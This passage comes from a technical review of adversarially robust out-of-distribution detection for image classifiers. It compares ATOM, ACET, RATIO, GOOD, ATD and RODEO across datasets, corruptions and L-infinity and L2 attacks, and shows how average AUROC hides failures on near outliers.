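The same method can do well or badly under corruption depending on $q$. Each selection below covers a quarter of the pool, from the hardest quarter at $q=0$ to the easiest at 0.75, and the figures are false positive rates under the corruption attack:

| $q$ | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 40.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.125 | 35.0% | 25.3% | 98.4% |
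| 0.25 | 42.0% | 22.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 44.9% | 33.9% | 93.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 41.0% | 97.6% |

When house numbers are the known classes, skipping the hardest eighth of the outliers raises the rate from 5.5% to 35.0%. On CIFAR-10, the hardest quarter is no better than the easiest, probably because too many of its pictures resemble the known classes.

This sensitivity matters because corruptions influenced the choice of $q$, though not the training itself, so they may not have been fully unseen. Chen and colleagues chose $q$ using the average false positive rate over all four conditions on separate validation images from Tiny Images. Including corruptions seems to have had a small effect. If they had used only the unaltered and L-infinity conditions, the same validation results would have led to the same $q$ for SVHN and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, they would have chosen 0.25, and the test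 result would have been 97.7% instead of 93.2%.

Neither CIFAR-100 figure is good enough for practical use. ATOM still has a higher AUROC under corruption (72%) than ACET (54%) or outlier exposure (45%). But at a threshold that accepts 95% of legitimate images, it accepts nearly every OOD input in at least one corrupted form, partly because it accepts 32% of them even without corruption.

Training on different outliers helps considerably. Chen and colleagues replaced Tiny Images with ImageNet-RC, which consists of random 32-by-32-pixel crops from shrunken ImageNet photographs. These crops seldom show a whole object from a known class, so ATOM could train on the hardest ones. Its rate under corruption on CIFAR-100 fell from 93.2% to 57.8%. ACET's fell from 99.5% to 81.6% and outlier exposure's from 100.0% to 86.8%, so the new outliers helped even methods that don't select the hardest ones.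 ATOM's failure on CIFAR-100 therefore depends partly on the training outliers, although its rate is still high with ImageNet-RC.

### How the later re-evaluation affects these results

Meinke and colleagues broke ATOM's CIFAR networks with stronger attacks, but these stayed within the L-infinity norm, so they did not retest the corruption results. There is also less reason to doubt the corruption results than the L-infinity ones, because the corruption attack tries all 75 corrupted copies of an image without using gradients, so flat regions can't cause it to miss the most damaging copy. The figures are accurate for those 75 changes, although other severities or mixtures of corruptions could do more damage.

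The L-infinity and combined figures are another matter. Separate false positive rates for the six test sets show how unevenly PGD worked on the CIFAR-10 version of ATOM:

| OOD inputs | Unaltered | Corruption | L-infinity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.7% | 51.8% | 0.7% | 51.8% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.3% | 16.4% | 0.4% | 17.3% |
| Places365 scenes | 6.3% | 31.4% | 7.0% | 33.0% |
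| Textures | 1.8% | 20.1% | 10.1% | 29.0% |
| iSUN scenes | 0.7% | 15.1% | 52.5% | 51.9% |
| LSUN scenes, shrunk | 0.4% | 16.8% | 52.8% | 50.3% |

The L-infinity attack had no effect on house numbers, but one of 75 ready-made distortions was enough to get half of the images accepted. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the false positive rate on house numbers was 37.78% and the AUROC was 93.68%, both before and after the L-infinity attack. The identical figures suggest that PGD had no usable gradient. Meinke and colleagues later lowered that AUROC to 0.2% with a much smaller budget.

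The combined attack has the same weakness. On house numbers, adding PGD to corruption did no further damage, so ATOM's average of 38.9% is probably far too low. Meinke and colleagues did not attack corrupted images, but a detector that fails against a stronger attack on clean OOD inputs is unlikely to withstand the same attack on corrupted ones.

Another problem is that the attack first picks the corruption that does the most damage by itself, which may not be the best starting point for PGD. On the shrunken LSUN scenes, the combined attack did less damage than the L-infinity attack alone. A better test would run PGD from several corrupted copies of each image and keep the most damaging result.

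Even this imperfect attack shows that a detector can resist corruption and L-infinity perturbations separately but fail when they are combined. With SVHN as the known classes, ATOM accepted 5.5% of OOD inputs under corruption and 7.0% under the L-infinity attack, but 96.3% under both. Each change may move the detector's score part of the way to the acceptance threshold, so that together they cross it. Or corruption may move the image out of a region where the loss is flat and give PGD a gradient to follow, in which case the 7.0% understated ATOM's vulnerability to L-infinity attacks. When trained on ImageNet-RC instead, ATOM accepted only 7.3% under the combined attack, but that network has not been tested against the stronger attacks.

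The re-evaluation also weakens the idea that L-infinity robustness carries over to corruptions. The CIFAR-10 version of ACET withstood the stronger attacks, yet it accepted more corrupted inputs than outlier exposure, which has no L-infinity robustness. ATOM without adversarial training also lacks L-infinity robustness, but it resists corruption almost as well as full ATOM.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

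Recent work on robust detectors has concentrated on norm-bounded attacks. In 2025, Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained ATOM on CIFAR-10 with different outliers to compare it with HALO. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, ATOM's AUROC was between 50% and 89% when the attack altered only OOD inputs, and at most 2.4% when it also altered in-distribution images. Their main comparison includes no corruptions. Stoica and colleagues, who published ROSS in 2026, list real-world corruptions and changes to an image's meaning as future work.

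*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) tests a detector built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The study corrupts both in-distribution and OOD images, so the detector isn't rewarded for rejecting everything that looks damaged. For most types of noise and blur, the AUROC stayed stable or fell gradually as the severity increased. These results can't be compared with ATOM's because the detector had no adversarial training and the study reports each corruption type separately, rather than the worst of 75 for each image. But they suggest that a general-purpose model trained on varied data may cope with corruption without a special defence.

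A defence can also mistake harmless noise for an attack. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests for this error in a detector that looks for adversarial changes rather than unfamiliar classes. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the detector's accuracy was 96.4% and its AUROC was 99%. The published table includes no other corruption types from the benchmark, so it provides little evidence about fog or blur.

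*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combines natural noise with adversarial patches, which are small printed or pasted regions that make a classifier choose a wrong class. It tests patch detectors on patches absent from training, and separately on noisy images after training without noise. The separate tests help show whether a failure came from an unfamiliar attack or an unfamiliar corruption. Testing HALO or AROS in a similar way, with corruptions on both in-distribution and OOD images, would show whether their L-infinity training helps outside any norm ball.

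## Does robustness extend to outlier datasets not used in training?

An attacker who keeps to the norm and budget used in training can still produce outliers unlike those the detector was trained on by starting from a different kind of image. For example, a detector trained on adversarially perturbed photographs may have to reject a perturbed image of a house number or a blurred pattern of random colours. In published tests, robustness learned from a large, varied collection of photographs carries over to most other outlier datasets, though least to images that resemble the known classes. Robustness learned from artificial noise carries over to far fewer datasets.

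### Between known classes and outliers

Adversarial training can give some robustness on OOD inputs even when it includes no outliers. Augustin and colleagues attacked OOD inputs with an L2 budget of 1.0 and measured the average AUROC of CIFAR-10 networks. An ordinary network scored 1.6%, a network adversarially trained on the known classes alone scored 57.4%, and RATIO-0.5 scored 83.6%. Adversarial training on the known classes alone therefore achieved 56 of the 82 points that RATIO-0.5 gained over the ordinary network, but 57.4% is still too close to chance to be useful.

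The outliers may not account for all of the other 26 points. RATIO's perturbation budget for outliers was the same in training as in the test, while the network without outliers trained only on perturbations of up to 0.5. A larger budget had already improved that network, so a further increase might have narrowed the gap.

Training on attacked outliers can also make a network more robust on in-distribution images. A network trained with ACET, which attacks only outliers, classified just over half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under an L2 attack of size 0.5. Augustin and colleagues think that this training teaches the network to ignore spurious features in all images. If it learns not to mistake a faint pattern of pixels for antlers in an outlier image of a chimpanzee, it probably won't make that mistake in a CIFAR-10 image of a dog.

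This second kind of transfer is unreliable. On SVHN, ACET's accuracy under the same attack was 29%. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad groups such as dogs and frogs, it was 6%, again at half the outlier budget. ACET was more robust to attacked OOD inputs on both datasets than on CIFAR-10, with average AUROCs of 96% and 91% compared with 82%, so failed outlier training can't explain the low accuracy. The network may recognize very different outliers by features it doesn't use to tell the known classes apart, so making those features robust would do little for classification. However, the networks and the number of attack steps also differed between datasets.

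Megyeri found a similar dependence on the dataset. Adding attacked outliers to adversarial training improved classification under attack on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference on MNIST, where accuracy was 92.4% without outliers and between 91.4% and 92.8% with them. Training only on known classes can't replace training on outliers for detection. When Megyeri attacked both known-class images and OOD inputs, CIFAR-10 networks trained without outliers did worse than chance at telling them apart, on average across 113 OOD test sets.

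### Training on noise or on photographs

Megyeri's thesis also compares different training outliers under otherwise similar conditions. The CIFAR-10 networks range from a 16-layer DenseNet with 1.1 million weights to a 52-layer one with 41.7 million. Each training batch contains 50 known-class images and 50 outliers, all perturbed by a ten-step PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A second series uses seven steps and an L2 budget of 0.5. The test attack uses 20 steps and ten restarts, and perturbs 1,000 known-class images and 1,000 outliers. Each AUROC is again the lowest over four attacked scores.

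Each network was trained with one of two outlier sets, either Tiny Images without the CIFAR-10 classes or synthetic noise of the kind that Hein and colleagues used for the original ACET. Half of the noise images begin as random pixels and half as training images with their pixels shuffled. Each image is then blurred, and its values are stretched over the full range from 0 to 1. The result keeps some of the overall statistics of real images but contains no objects. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Megyeri chose the weight λ of the outlier term separately for each network, according to its classification accuracy under attack.

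These AUROCs are for the smallest network, with cross-entropy as the training and detection score and an L-infinity attack on both sides. The first column averages the results for the ten SVHN digits.

| Training outliers | House numbers | Tiny Images, held out | Synthetic noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 33% | 39% | 47% |
| Synthetic noise | 56% | 30% | 98% | 38% |
| Tiny Images | 59% | 60% | 50% | 98% |

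Training on blurred synthetic noise makes the detector almost perfect on new samples of that noise but doesn't help it detect outlier photographs, or even uniform noise, which consists of random pixels without blur. Megyeri concludes that the network overfits the synthetic noise, as Hendrycks and colleagues had found in experiments without adversarial attacks.

The house numbers don't fit this account, because training on synthetic noise raised their AUROC by 17 points, almost as much as training on photographs did. Megyeri repeated the comparison with four networks and three training objectives, and training on noise worked at least as well for house numbers as training on millions of photographs. Across these twelve combinations, the average AUROC on house numbers was 58% to 72% after training on noise and 55% to 66% after training on photographs.

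Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest an explanation in a different context. When they trained detectors with house numbers as the known classes, smoothed noise was the hardest of their OOD datasets, and they note that the two kinds of image are similarly smooth. Robustness may therefore transfer between images with similar low-level structure, whatever they depict. Uniform noise is in the same general category as synthetic noise, but it lacks synthetic noise's smoothness.

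Training on photographs covers more outlier types. Across the twelve combinations, AUROC was at least 96% on uniform noise but only 44% to 58% on synthetic noise, which is around chance. Larger networks did not remove this weakness.

The photograph-trained detector had an AUROC of only 60% on held-out images from its own training collection and 59% on house numbers. Its robustness barely dropped on house numbers, but it was already low on the training collection. To distinguish poor transfer from robustness that was low to begin with, a tester needs results on held-out images from the training collection as well as on each unseen dataset.

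Photograph-trained networks did better throughout under the L2 budget of 0.5, with AUROCs of 78% to 85% on held-out Tiny Images and 55% to 74% on synthetic noise. Megyeri takes this as a sign that L2 training generalizes better to new outliers. But the L2 attack was also weaker, since a change within the L-infinity budget of 8/255 can have an L2 norm more than three times the L2 budget. The AUROC rose about as much on held-out Tiny Images as on the noise, as one would expect from a weaker attack.

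### Better transfer on MNIST

On MNIST, both of Megyeri's outlier training sets seemed to transfer almost perfectly to other outliers. One was again synthetic noise, and the other was KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Without outliers in training, the average AUROC was 47% on the Japanese characters and 65% on clothing. After training on noise, it was at least 97% on every class of both datasets. After training on Japanese characters, it was at least 96% on every class of clothing and about 100% on both kinds of noise.

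These figures are best treated as generous upper limits, for two reasons. First, the attack may have been too weak. It used a budget of 0.3, or 0.1 on clothing, with 100 steps from 50 starting points. Random starts often fail on MNIST detectors at a budget of 0.3, and more restarts of the same kind don't necessarily solve the problem. Second, MNIST is an easy case, since white digits on a black background differ from most other images in simple ways.

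In the MNIST experiments, detection also got worse when the detection score didn't match the training loss. The network trained on Japanese characters as outliers used the cross-entropy loss. When Megyeri switched its detection score to log-sum-exp, the AUROC on new Japanese characters fell from nearly 100% to 87%. It fell to 54% on uniform noise and 50% on synthetic noise. Testing only on the outlier type used in training would have shown a modest loss and missed that the detector had become useless on noise.

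### One broad outlier set and many test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained ACET on 50 million Tiny Images and tested it on several datasets not used in its training. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, ordered by the AUROC under attack. The attack changed only OOD inputs, by up to 0.01 in the L-infinity norm, as in training. Outlier exposure training used the same images without attacking them.

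| OOD inputs | Outlier exposure, attack | ACET, no attack | ACET, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 75.7% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Smooth noise | 11.3% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Classrooms | 20.0% | 98.3% | 91.2% |
| Tiny Images, held out | 20.5% | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| House numbers | 3.7% | 96.6% | 88.0% |
| ImageNet without CIFAR-10 classes | 12.1% | 89.5% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.0% | 90.7% | 74.5% |

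The benefit of attacking the outliers during training extends beyond the training collection, Tiny Images. It is 68 points on held-out Tiny Images and between 63 and 88 points on five of the six unseen datasets. The exception is uniform noise, where outlier exposure was already fairly robust. Under attack, ACET did better on three of the unseen datasets than on held-out Tiny Images.

ACET's results put the datasets in nearly the same order with and without an attack, and the detector does worst on the same ones. The two lowest rows contain photographs of objects and animals, many of which resemble a CIFAR-10 class. An ordinary test therefore gives a useful first indication of which unseen datasets are worth testing with a compute-intensive attack. It does not show whether a detector is robust at all, since outlier exposure had an AUROC of 99.5% on smooth noise before the attack and 11.3%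 after it.

Augustin and colleagues found a similar order with a separately trained ACET network and an L2 attack of 1.0. The AUROC was 99.9% on uniform noise, 87.9% on classrooms, 84.5% on smooth noise, 76.1% on house numbers, 72.8% on ImageNet and 69.9% on CIFAR-100. This agreement matters because Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET and found the training erratic.

The test datasets in these experiments are unseen only in a weak sense. Tiny Images, the training set, contains pictures for a huge range of English nouns, so a new dataset of classrooms or animals may not contain new kinds of images. The results show that training on a very broad collection prepares a detector for many narrower ones, but the experiments don't cover training on a narrow collection, such as pictures of food alone.

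Detectors for other known classes have different weak points. With house numbers as the known classes and a budget of 0.03, ACET had an AUROC of at least 99.3% on every photographic dataset, but 96.3% on uniform noise and 83.5% on smooth noise. With MNIST digits and a budget of 0.3, it reached at least 98.4% on clothing, printed letters, photographs and uniform noise, and did much worse only on handwritten characters. In both cases, ACET did worst on images that share a feature with the known classes, which is smoothness for the house numbers and pen strokes for the digits.

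Results on smooth noise also differ between studies. For CIFAR-10, ACET did 10 points better on smooth noise than on held-out Tiny Images, while Megyeri's small photograph-trained network did 10 points worse. Megyeri also attacked the known-class images, but this is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the same attacked images were compared with both kinds of OOD input. The budget is a more plausible cause, since Megyeri's 8/255 is about three times the 0.01 used for ACET. Training on photographs may prepare a detector for small changes to smooth noise but not for larger ones, even when training uses the larger budget.

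### When a good average hides poor transfer

Comparing RATIO with adversarial training without outliers measures the outliers' contribution more cleanly. The next table makes this comparison for three sets of known classes, using the networks of Augustin and colleagues with an in-distribution budget of 0.25. Each cell gives the AUROC for training without outliers, then for training with attacked Tiny Images. The attack changes only OOD inputs, by up to 1.0 in the L2 norm.

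| OOD inputs | Known: CIFAR-10 | Known: SVHN | Known: CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 43.7% → 99.8% | 18.9% → 28.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.8% → 73.0% | 39.5% → 99.8% | – |
| ImageNet | 36.8% → 73.5% | 43.7% → 99.9% | 23.3% → 31.3% |
| Classrooms | 36.5% → 89.1% | 42.4% → 99.9% | 21.3% → 59.2% |
| House numbers | 40.1% → 81.1% | – | 20.6% → 42.6% |
| Smooth noise | 38.8% → 89.4% | 52.7% → 85.7% | 22.2% → 67.5% |
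| Uniform noise | 67.8% → 99.8% | 67.7% → 99.9% | 42.2% → 97.5% |

The photographs help the CIFAR-10 and SVHN detectors on every dataset. The SVHN detector's results are nearly perfect except, again, on smooth noise. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, however, the same outliers add 55 points on uniform noise but only 10 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. This detector averages 54.5%, slightly better than chance, but is below chance on three of the six datasets.

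The outlier collection is almost the same in all three columns, so how much a collection helps depends on the known classes too. A detector for house numbers can reject nearly any photograph by its general appearance. A detector for CIFAR-100 has to accept photographs of a hundred kinds of things and reject all others, which leaves less room for a safe margin around the outliers. Even without an attack, the CIFAR-100 RATIO network had an AUROC of only 73.2% on CIFAR-10 outliers.

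### Generating outlier features during training

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training on a fixed set of outliers works only if those outliers closely resemble the OOD inputs the detector meets in use, which they say is rare. The results for Tiny Images suggest that their view is too pessimistic for a very broad collection, but it may be right for narrower ones, such as the food photographs on which they trained ALOE.

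The artificial outliers in their detector, ATD, change throughout training. ATD takes this idea from OpenGAN, an earlier detector in which a generator turns random numbers into artificial examples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real examples of the known classes. As the discriminator improves, the generator must produce more convincing fakes. Because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator, Azizmalayeri and colleagues regard its fakes as adversarial examples that need no further attack.

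A generator of whole images ran into a difficulty. Attacking the known-class images makes the discriminator's task harder, so the generator can fool it easily and has no reason to explore further. ATD therefore generates features instead of images. The objective is

$$\min_G\max_C\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\min_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\log C(\phi(z))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\min_{\|z-x'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\log\big(1-C(\phi(z))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\Big[\log\big(1-C(G(n))\big)\Big].$$

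$\phi(z)$ stands for the features of an image $z$, and $C$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to features belonging to a known class. The generator $G$ makes artificial features from random numbers $n$. The first term rewards the discriminator for accepting attacked known-class images, the second for rejecting attacked real outliers, and the third for rejecting artificial features. The weight $\alpha$ balances real and artificial outliers. The classifier that computes $\phi$ stays fixed, and its adversarial training used only known classes.

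Azizmalayeri and colleagues illustrate the design of ATD with points in a plane. They trained a small network to separate known points from fixed outliers and from random points, which were redrawn in every pass and served as generated outliers. Attacking the known points widened the accepted region around them, but less on the side facing the fixed outliers. Attacking the fixed outliers tightened the region only on that side. Attacking the random points did not make the network robust to outliers, perhaps because the points kept moving. ATD therefore leaves its generated features unattacked.

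This example also supports the worry about fixed outliers, because the protection against outliers appeared where the real outliers were, and the generated points did not extend it to other directions. Azizmalayeri and colleagues add that robustness for known classes may conflict with robustness for outliers, since each needs a margin in the same space. RATIO shows that the two can also help each other in a real network. Both may be true if shared features generally help but the margins compete wherever an outlier lies close to a known class.

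The training objective also doesn't reward the generator for breadth, although Azizmalayeri and colleagues hope that an ideal generator would cover a broad range of OOD inputs. $G$ affects only the last term, which it lowers by making features that $C$ accepts. It could do this very well by copying the features of real dogs and trucks, but such copies aren't outliers. Variety therefore has to come from imperfect training or from the real outliers in the second term. Nothing ensures that any actual image would have the generated features, either.

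ATD's robustness varies across datasets. In tests by Mirzaei and Mathis, its AUROC under attack was about 30 points higher on LSUN scenes than on house numbers or CIFAR-100. ATD beat ALOE by 12 to 21 points on these three datasets. This lead can't be credited entirely to the generator, because ATD also has a separate discriminator and a pretrained robust feature extractor.

### Making outliers to suit the known classes

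Other work generates artificial outliers as images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, from a 2025 CVPR workshop, starts with synthetic outliers and alters them during training to lower their energy, the negative log-sum-exp of the classifier's logits, so that the classifier scores them as more in-distribution. In its tests, the method improved both ordinary OOD detection and robustness on OOD inputs without harming classification. It needs no real outliers, so it suits applications where they are hard to collect. Megyeri's noise experiments suggest reporting adversarial AUROC separately for smooth images, sharp noise and photographs when evaluating any such method.

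RODEO uses a text-to-image model to generate varied near outliers adapted to the known classes, then trains adversarially on them. In principle this addresses the weakness in the tables above, where robustness was lowest on photographs resembling the known classes. It also replaces a general collection with outliers made for the task, which should matter most when the known images are unlike anything in Tiny Images.

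RODEO's adversarial AUROC ranges from 70.2% on CIFAR-10 to 14.9% on MVTec-AD, which contains photographs of manufactured goods with and without defects. The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on the test. Mirzaei and Mathis measured a much lower AUROC for RODEO with CIFAR-100 as the OOD inputs, about the same as ATD's.

The result on MVTec-AD is far below chance, so under attack the detector usually rates defective products as more normal than intact ones. The outliers in this dataset are the same product with a scratch, a stain or a missing part. A text-to-image model can readily generate a different animal or vehicle, but the defects it generates may not resemble real ones closely enough to train the detector well. Robustness on this task may also be limited under any training, because an attacker only has to hide or imitate a small flaw rather than turn one object into another.

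## What happens when outliers resemble the known classes?

For a CIFAR-10 detector, near OOD inputs, such as a photograph of a wolf, are harder to detect than far ones, such as a handwritten digit, even without an attack. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of one network, some of them adversarially trained, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. Their eight OOD test sets fell into four categories: near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic images designed to test specific weaknesses such as sensor failures. The category explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor, and the near sets were the hardest. Without the near sets, the share explained by the pairing of network and method rose from 21% to 33%. All the methods struggled on near inputs, so the choice of method mattered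 less there.

### How an average hides a failure

If a share $w_j$ of the OOD inputs comes from class $j$, the overall AUROC is the weighted average of the class results:

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_j w_j\,\text{AUROC}_j.$$

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 95% on eighty outlier classes and 20% on twenty others. If the test set has equally many images of each class, the overall AUROC is 80%. That figure describes the detector's performance well if all hundred classes are equally common in use. But an attacker can choose the starting image, and will choose one from the twenty classes where the detector does poorly.

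The label "near" hides differences between outliers in the same way, because it usually applies to a whole dataset. CIFAR-100 counts as near for CIFAR-10, but it contains dinner plates, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10, as well as wolves, which resemble its dogs.

### A hundred classes, one by one

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, grouped into twenty superclasses of five classes each. Megyeri tested networks of four designs with several kinds of outlier training, treating each class as a separate OOD dataset and attacking both the CIFAR-10 images and the OOD inputs. Regardless of network size or training outliers, detection stayed close to chance for most classes in six superclasses: large carnivores, reptiles, aquatic mammals, small mammals, medium-sized mammals, and large omnivores and herbivores. Five superclasses reached an AUROC of about 70% or more: flowers, food containers, fruit and vegetables,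 household electrical devices, and people.

For one large network design, the table shows results for some superclasses, averaged over the five classes in each. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 and the L2 budget was 0.5. "Photographs" means training on attacked Tiny Images.

| Superclass | L-infinity, no outliers | L-infinity, photographs | L2, no outliers | L2, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
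| Food containers | 36% | 77% | 51% | 88% |
| Flowers | 34% | 73% | 49% | 88% |
| Large man-made outdoor things | 39% | 58% | 54% | 81% |
| Trees | 39% | 56% | 55% | 82% |
| Fish | 36% | 53% | 51% | 66% |
| Insects | 34% | 50% | 48% | 65% |
| Small mammals | 36% | 45% | 46% | 53% |
| Reptiles | 35% | 44% | 48% | 57% |
| Large carnivores | 33% | 42% | 45% | 52% |

When the detector is trained without outliers, the L-infinity attack defeats it about equally on every superclass. Training with photographs as outliers adds about 40 points for flowers and food containers but only 9 for large carnivores, reptiles and small mammals. The difference between these groups therefore comes almost entirely from outlier training, which helps most on the classes that look least like CIFAR-10.

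The L-infinity results are worse than "close to chance" suggests. In all twelve combinations of network design and training objective that used photographs, the average for large carnivores was between 31% and 42%. Under attack, these detectors usually score a bear or a wolf as more in-distribution than a CIFAR-10 image. The more likely cause is the conflict between the two training terms, since many of these animals have much the same fur, ears and legs as dogs and cats. A lack of suitable outliers is probably not the cause, since Tiny Images covers such a wide range of nouns that it must contain many bears and lizards.

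The network's predicted classes support this explanation. It mostly classified large carnivores as cats, dogs and other CIFAR-10 animals, and large omnivores and herbivores as horses and deer. But it often classified aquatic mammals as airplanes, ships and birds, probably because whales, ships and airplanes all tend to appear against water or sky.

Results can also vary within a superclass. Under the L-infinity attack, the network above scored 87% on oranges but only 55% on mushrooms, which Megyeri found it often classified as frogs. It often classified babies as dogs, and babies were harder to detect than men or women. Among vehicles, it scored 60% on bicycles, 25% on buses and 13% on pickup trucks. The pickup truck figure may overstate the problem, because a user who considers a pickup truck a truck would want the detector to accept it.

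Megyeri concludes that semantic similarity matters more than the size of the network or of the outlier collection. The evidence is partly circular, since the thesis uses the network's own predictions to help identify the similar CIFAR-10 classes. It would be stronger with a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses one in an experiment without attacks. The researchers trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and a third class for outliers, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. They then used a language model to measure the similarity of the other class names. The network classified bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

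### Does L2 training generalize better?

Megyeri groups fish, insects, trees and large man-made outdoor things separately because the detectors perform better on them under the L2 threat model than under L-infinity. Megyeri bases the view that L2 training generalizes better partly on this group. In the thesis, Megyeri also suggests combining the two threat models.

The two budgets are not equally severe, however. For the superclasses in the table, networks trained without outliers have an AUROC 10 to 16 points higher under L2. Outlier training can't be the cause, so this is roughly the gain to expect from an easier test, perhaps together with better L2 training on the known classes. With photographs as outliers, fish gain 13 points and insects 15, about the same as the 15 and 14 they gain without outlier training. Fish and insects appear to belong to a special group only because this gain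 raises their AUROC from about 50% to about 65%.

Trees and man-made outdoor things gain 26 and 23 points, clearly more than the 16 and 15 they gain without outlier training. The smallest network shows a similar pattern for trees. Outlier training may therefore really transfer better under L2 for some classes, but the evidence covers only two of the four superclasses. A fairer comparison would first adjust the L2 budget so that networks without outlier training did equally well under both attacks.

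### Handwritten letters and digits

A detector can learn to reject outliers that resemble the known classes and still have almost no robustness to attacks on them. The clearest example is a set of MNIST digit detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with Tiny Images as outliers. None of these detectors trained on letters. The tests used handwritten letters from EMNIST, hand-drawn characters from 20 Omniglot alphabets, and printed letters from notMNIST. GOOD-0 uses the same kind of outlier loss as GOOD-100 but applies it only to unaltered outliers. Each cell gives the AUROC without an attack and then with an L-infinity attack of 0.3 on the OOD inputs.

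| Detector | Handwritten letters | Omniglot | Printed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.0% → 31.4% | 97.9% → 38.6% | 91.9% → 38.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 92.7% → 50.9% | 98.5% → 51.0% | 99.9% → 96.8% |
| ACET | 95.9% → 61.5% | 99.5% → 76.5% | 100.0% → 99.5% |
| GOOD-0 | 92.9% → 55.0% | 98.6% → 55.7% | 99.9% → 97.7% |
| GOOD-100 | 99.0% → 53.8% | 98.6% → 50.7% | 100.0% → 99.9% |

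GOOD-100 separates unaltered handwritten letters from digits almost perfectly, which is about as well as can be expected, since some letters, such as i and l, can look exactly like a 1. Under attack it is barely better than chance, even though the attack doesn't turn the letters into digits. White strokes keep a brightness of at least 0.7 and the black background stays at or below 0.3, so a person could still read a letter such as H.

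Comparing GOOD-100 with GOOD-0 isolates the effect of the worst-case loss. On unaltered handwritten letters, this loss raises the AUROC by 6 points, but under attack the AUROC is 1 point lower, and on Omniglot it is 5 points lower. On clothing, a far dataset, the loss raises the attacked AUROC from 82.3% to 96.5%. Semantic generalization, the ability to reject new classes, can therefore improve while robust generalization worsens.

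ACET outperforms GOOD-100 under attack on both handwritten sets, by 8 points on EMNIST and 26 on Omniglot, so the size of its advantage depends heavily on the test set. The figures measured under attack may be far too high, since GOOD-100's proven lower limit on handwritten letters is only 3.3%.

The difficult letters are the handwritten ones, which share pen strokes with the digits. Every detector except the ordinary network rejects printed letters well, even under attack. The network's confidence also doesn't always match how similar a letter looks to a person. GOOD-100's average confidence is highest on i and l, as one would expect, but it is generally low on o, which people often can't tell from a zero, and surprisingly high on y.

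The detectors also differ in how confident they are on outliers, which AUROC does not show. On unaltered handwritten letters, ACET's average confidence is 75.0%, compared with 27.1% for GOOD-100. ACET still has an AUROC of 95.9% because its confidence on digits is even higher, averaging 99.6%. On most letters, ACET's confidence would badly mislead anyone who took it as the probability that the answer is right.

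### New classes and familiar classes that look different

Rejecting an unfamiliar image, as we have assumed so far, is right under a semantic shift, in which the image shows a new class and no label can be correct. In a covariate shift, the class is known but looks different, as in a cartoon of a dog, a printed digit instead of a handwritten one, or a noisy photograph. In many applications, the classifier should label such images correctly instead of rejecting them.

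Outlier exposure can make a classifier less accurate on the classes it knows. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, it lowered classification accuracy by over 10% on images with a covariate shift, and also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The researchers attribute this to the training objective, which rewards uncertainty on a large, varied set of images. A network that has learned to be unsure about most unfamiliar images may also be unsure about an unfamiliar image of a dog, even though dogs are one of the CIFAR-10 classes.

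Adversarial outlier training teaches the detector to be uncertain throughout a ball around each outlier, so it could do more harm than outlier training without attacks. It could instead do less, because attacked outliers sometimes make the features for the known classes more robust. The experiment involved no attacks, so it doesn't show which happens.

The distinction also affects how to interpret good results on far inputs. GOOD-100 may reject printed letters because they are letters or because they are printed. In the second case it would also reject printed digits, which would be a mistake for most purposes. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test printed digits. A detector that rejects everything in an unfamiliar style can get excellent results on far OOD sets, but a test that also includes familiar classes in that style would show that it rejects them too.

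### Recent detectors on near inputs

Researchers have made more progress on unaltered outliers that resemble the known classes than on attacked ones. Such outliers are difficult partly because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of its images correctly, but training had not required it to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and a detector based on its features had an AUROC of only 53.7% on dogs.

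Large pretrained models help because they learn a wider range of features. The same study used ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes similar to those of ImageNet. A detector built on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, wrongly accepted 80% of these images when its threshold accepted 95% of ImageNet images. With the largest version of DINOv2, a model pretrained on a vast set of internet images, the rate fell to 45%. Part of the remaining error comes from the features themselves. Even a linear classifier trained on DINOv2 features of both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD images, which a real detector couldn't be, fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

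This progress doesn't carry over to attacked inputs. *RODEO* compares detectors with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and three OOD sets: Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of 200 classes), Places (scenes) and MNIST. One of the detectors uses a vision transformer, a type of network that usually relies on pretraining with a large image collection. The table gives the AUROC without an attack and under 1,000-step PGD.

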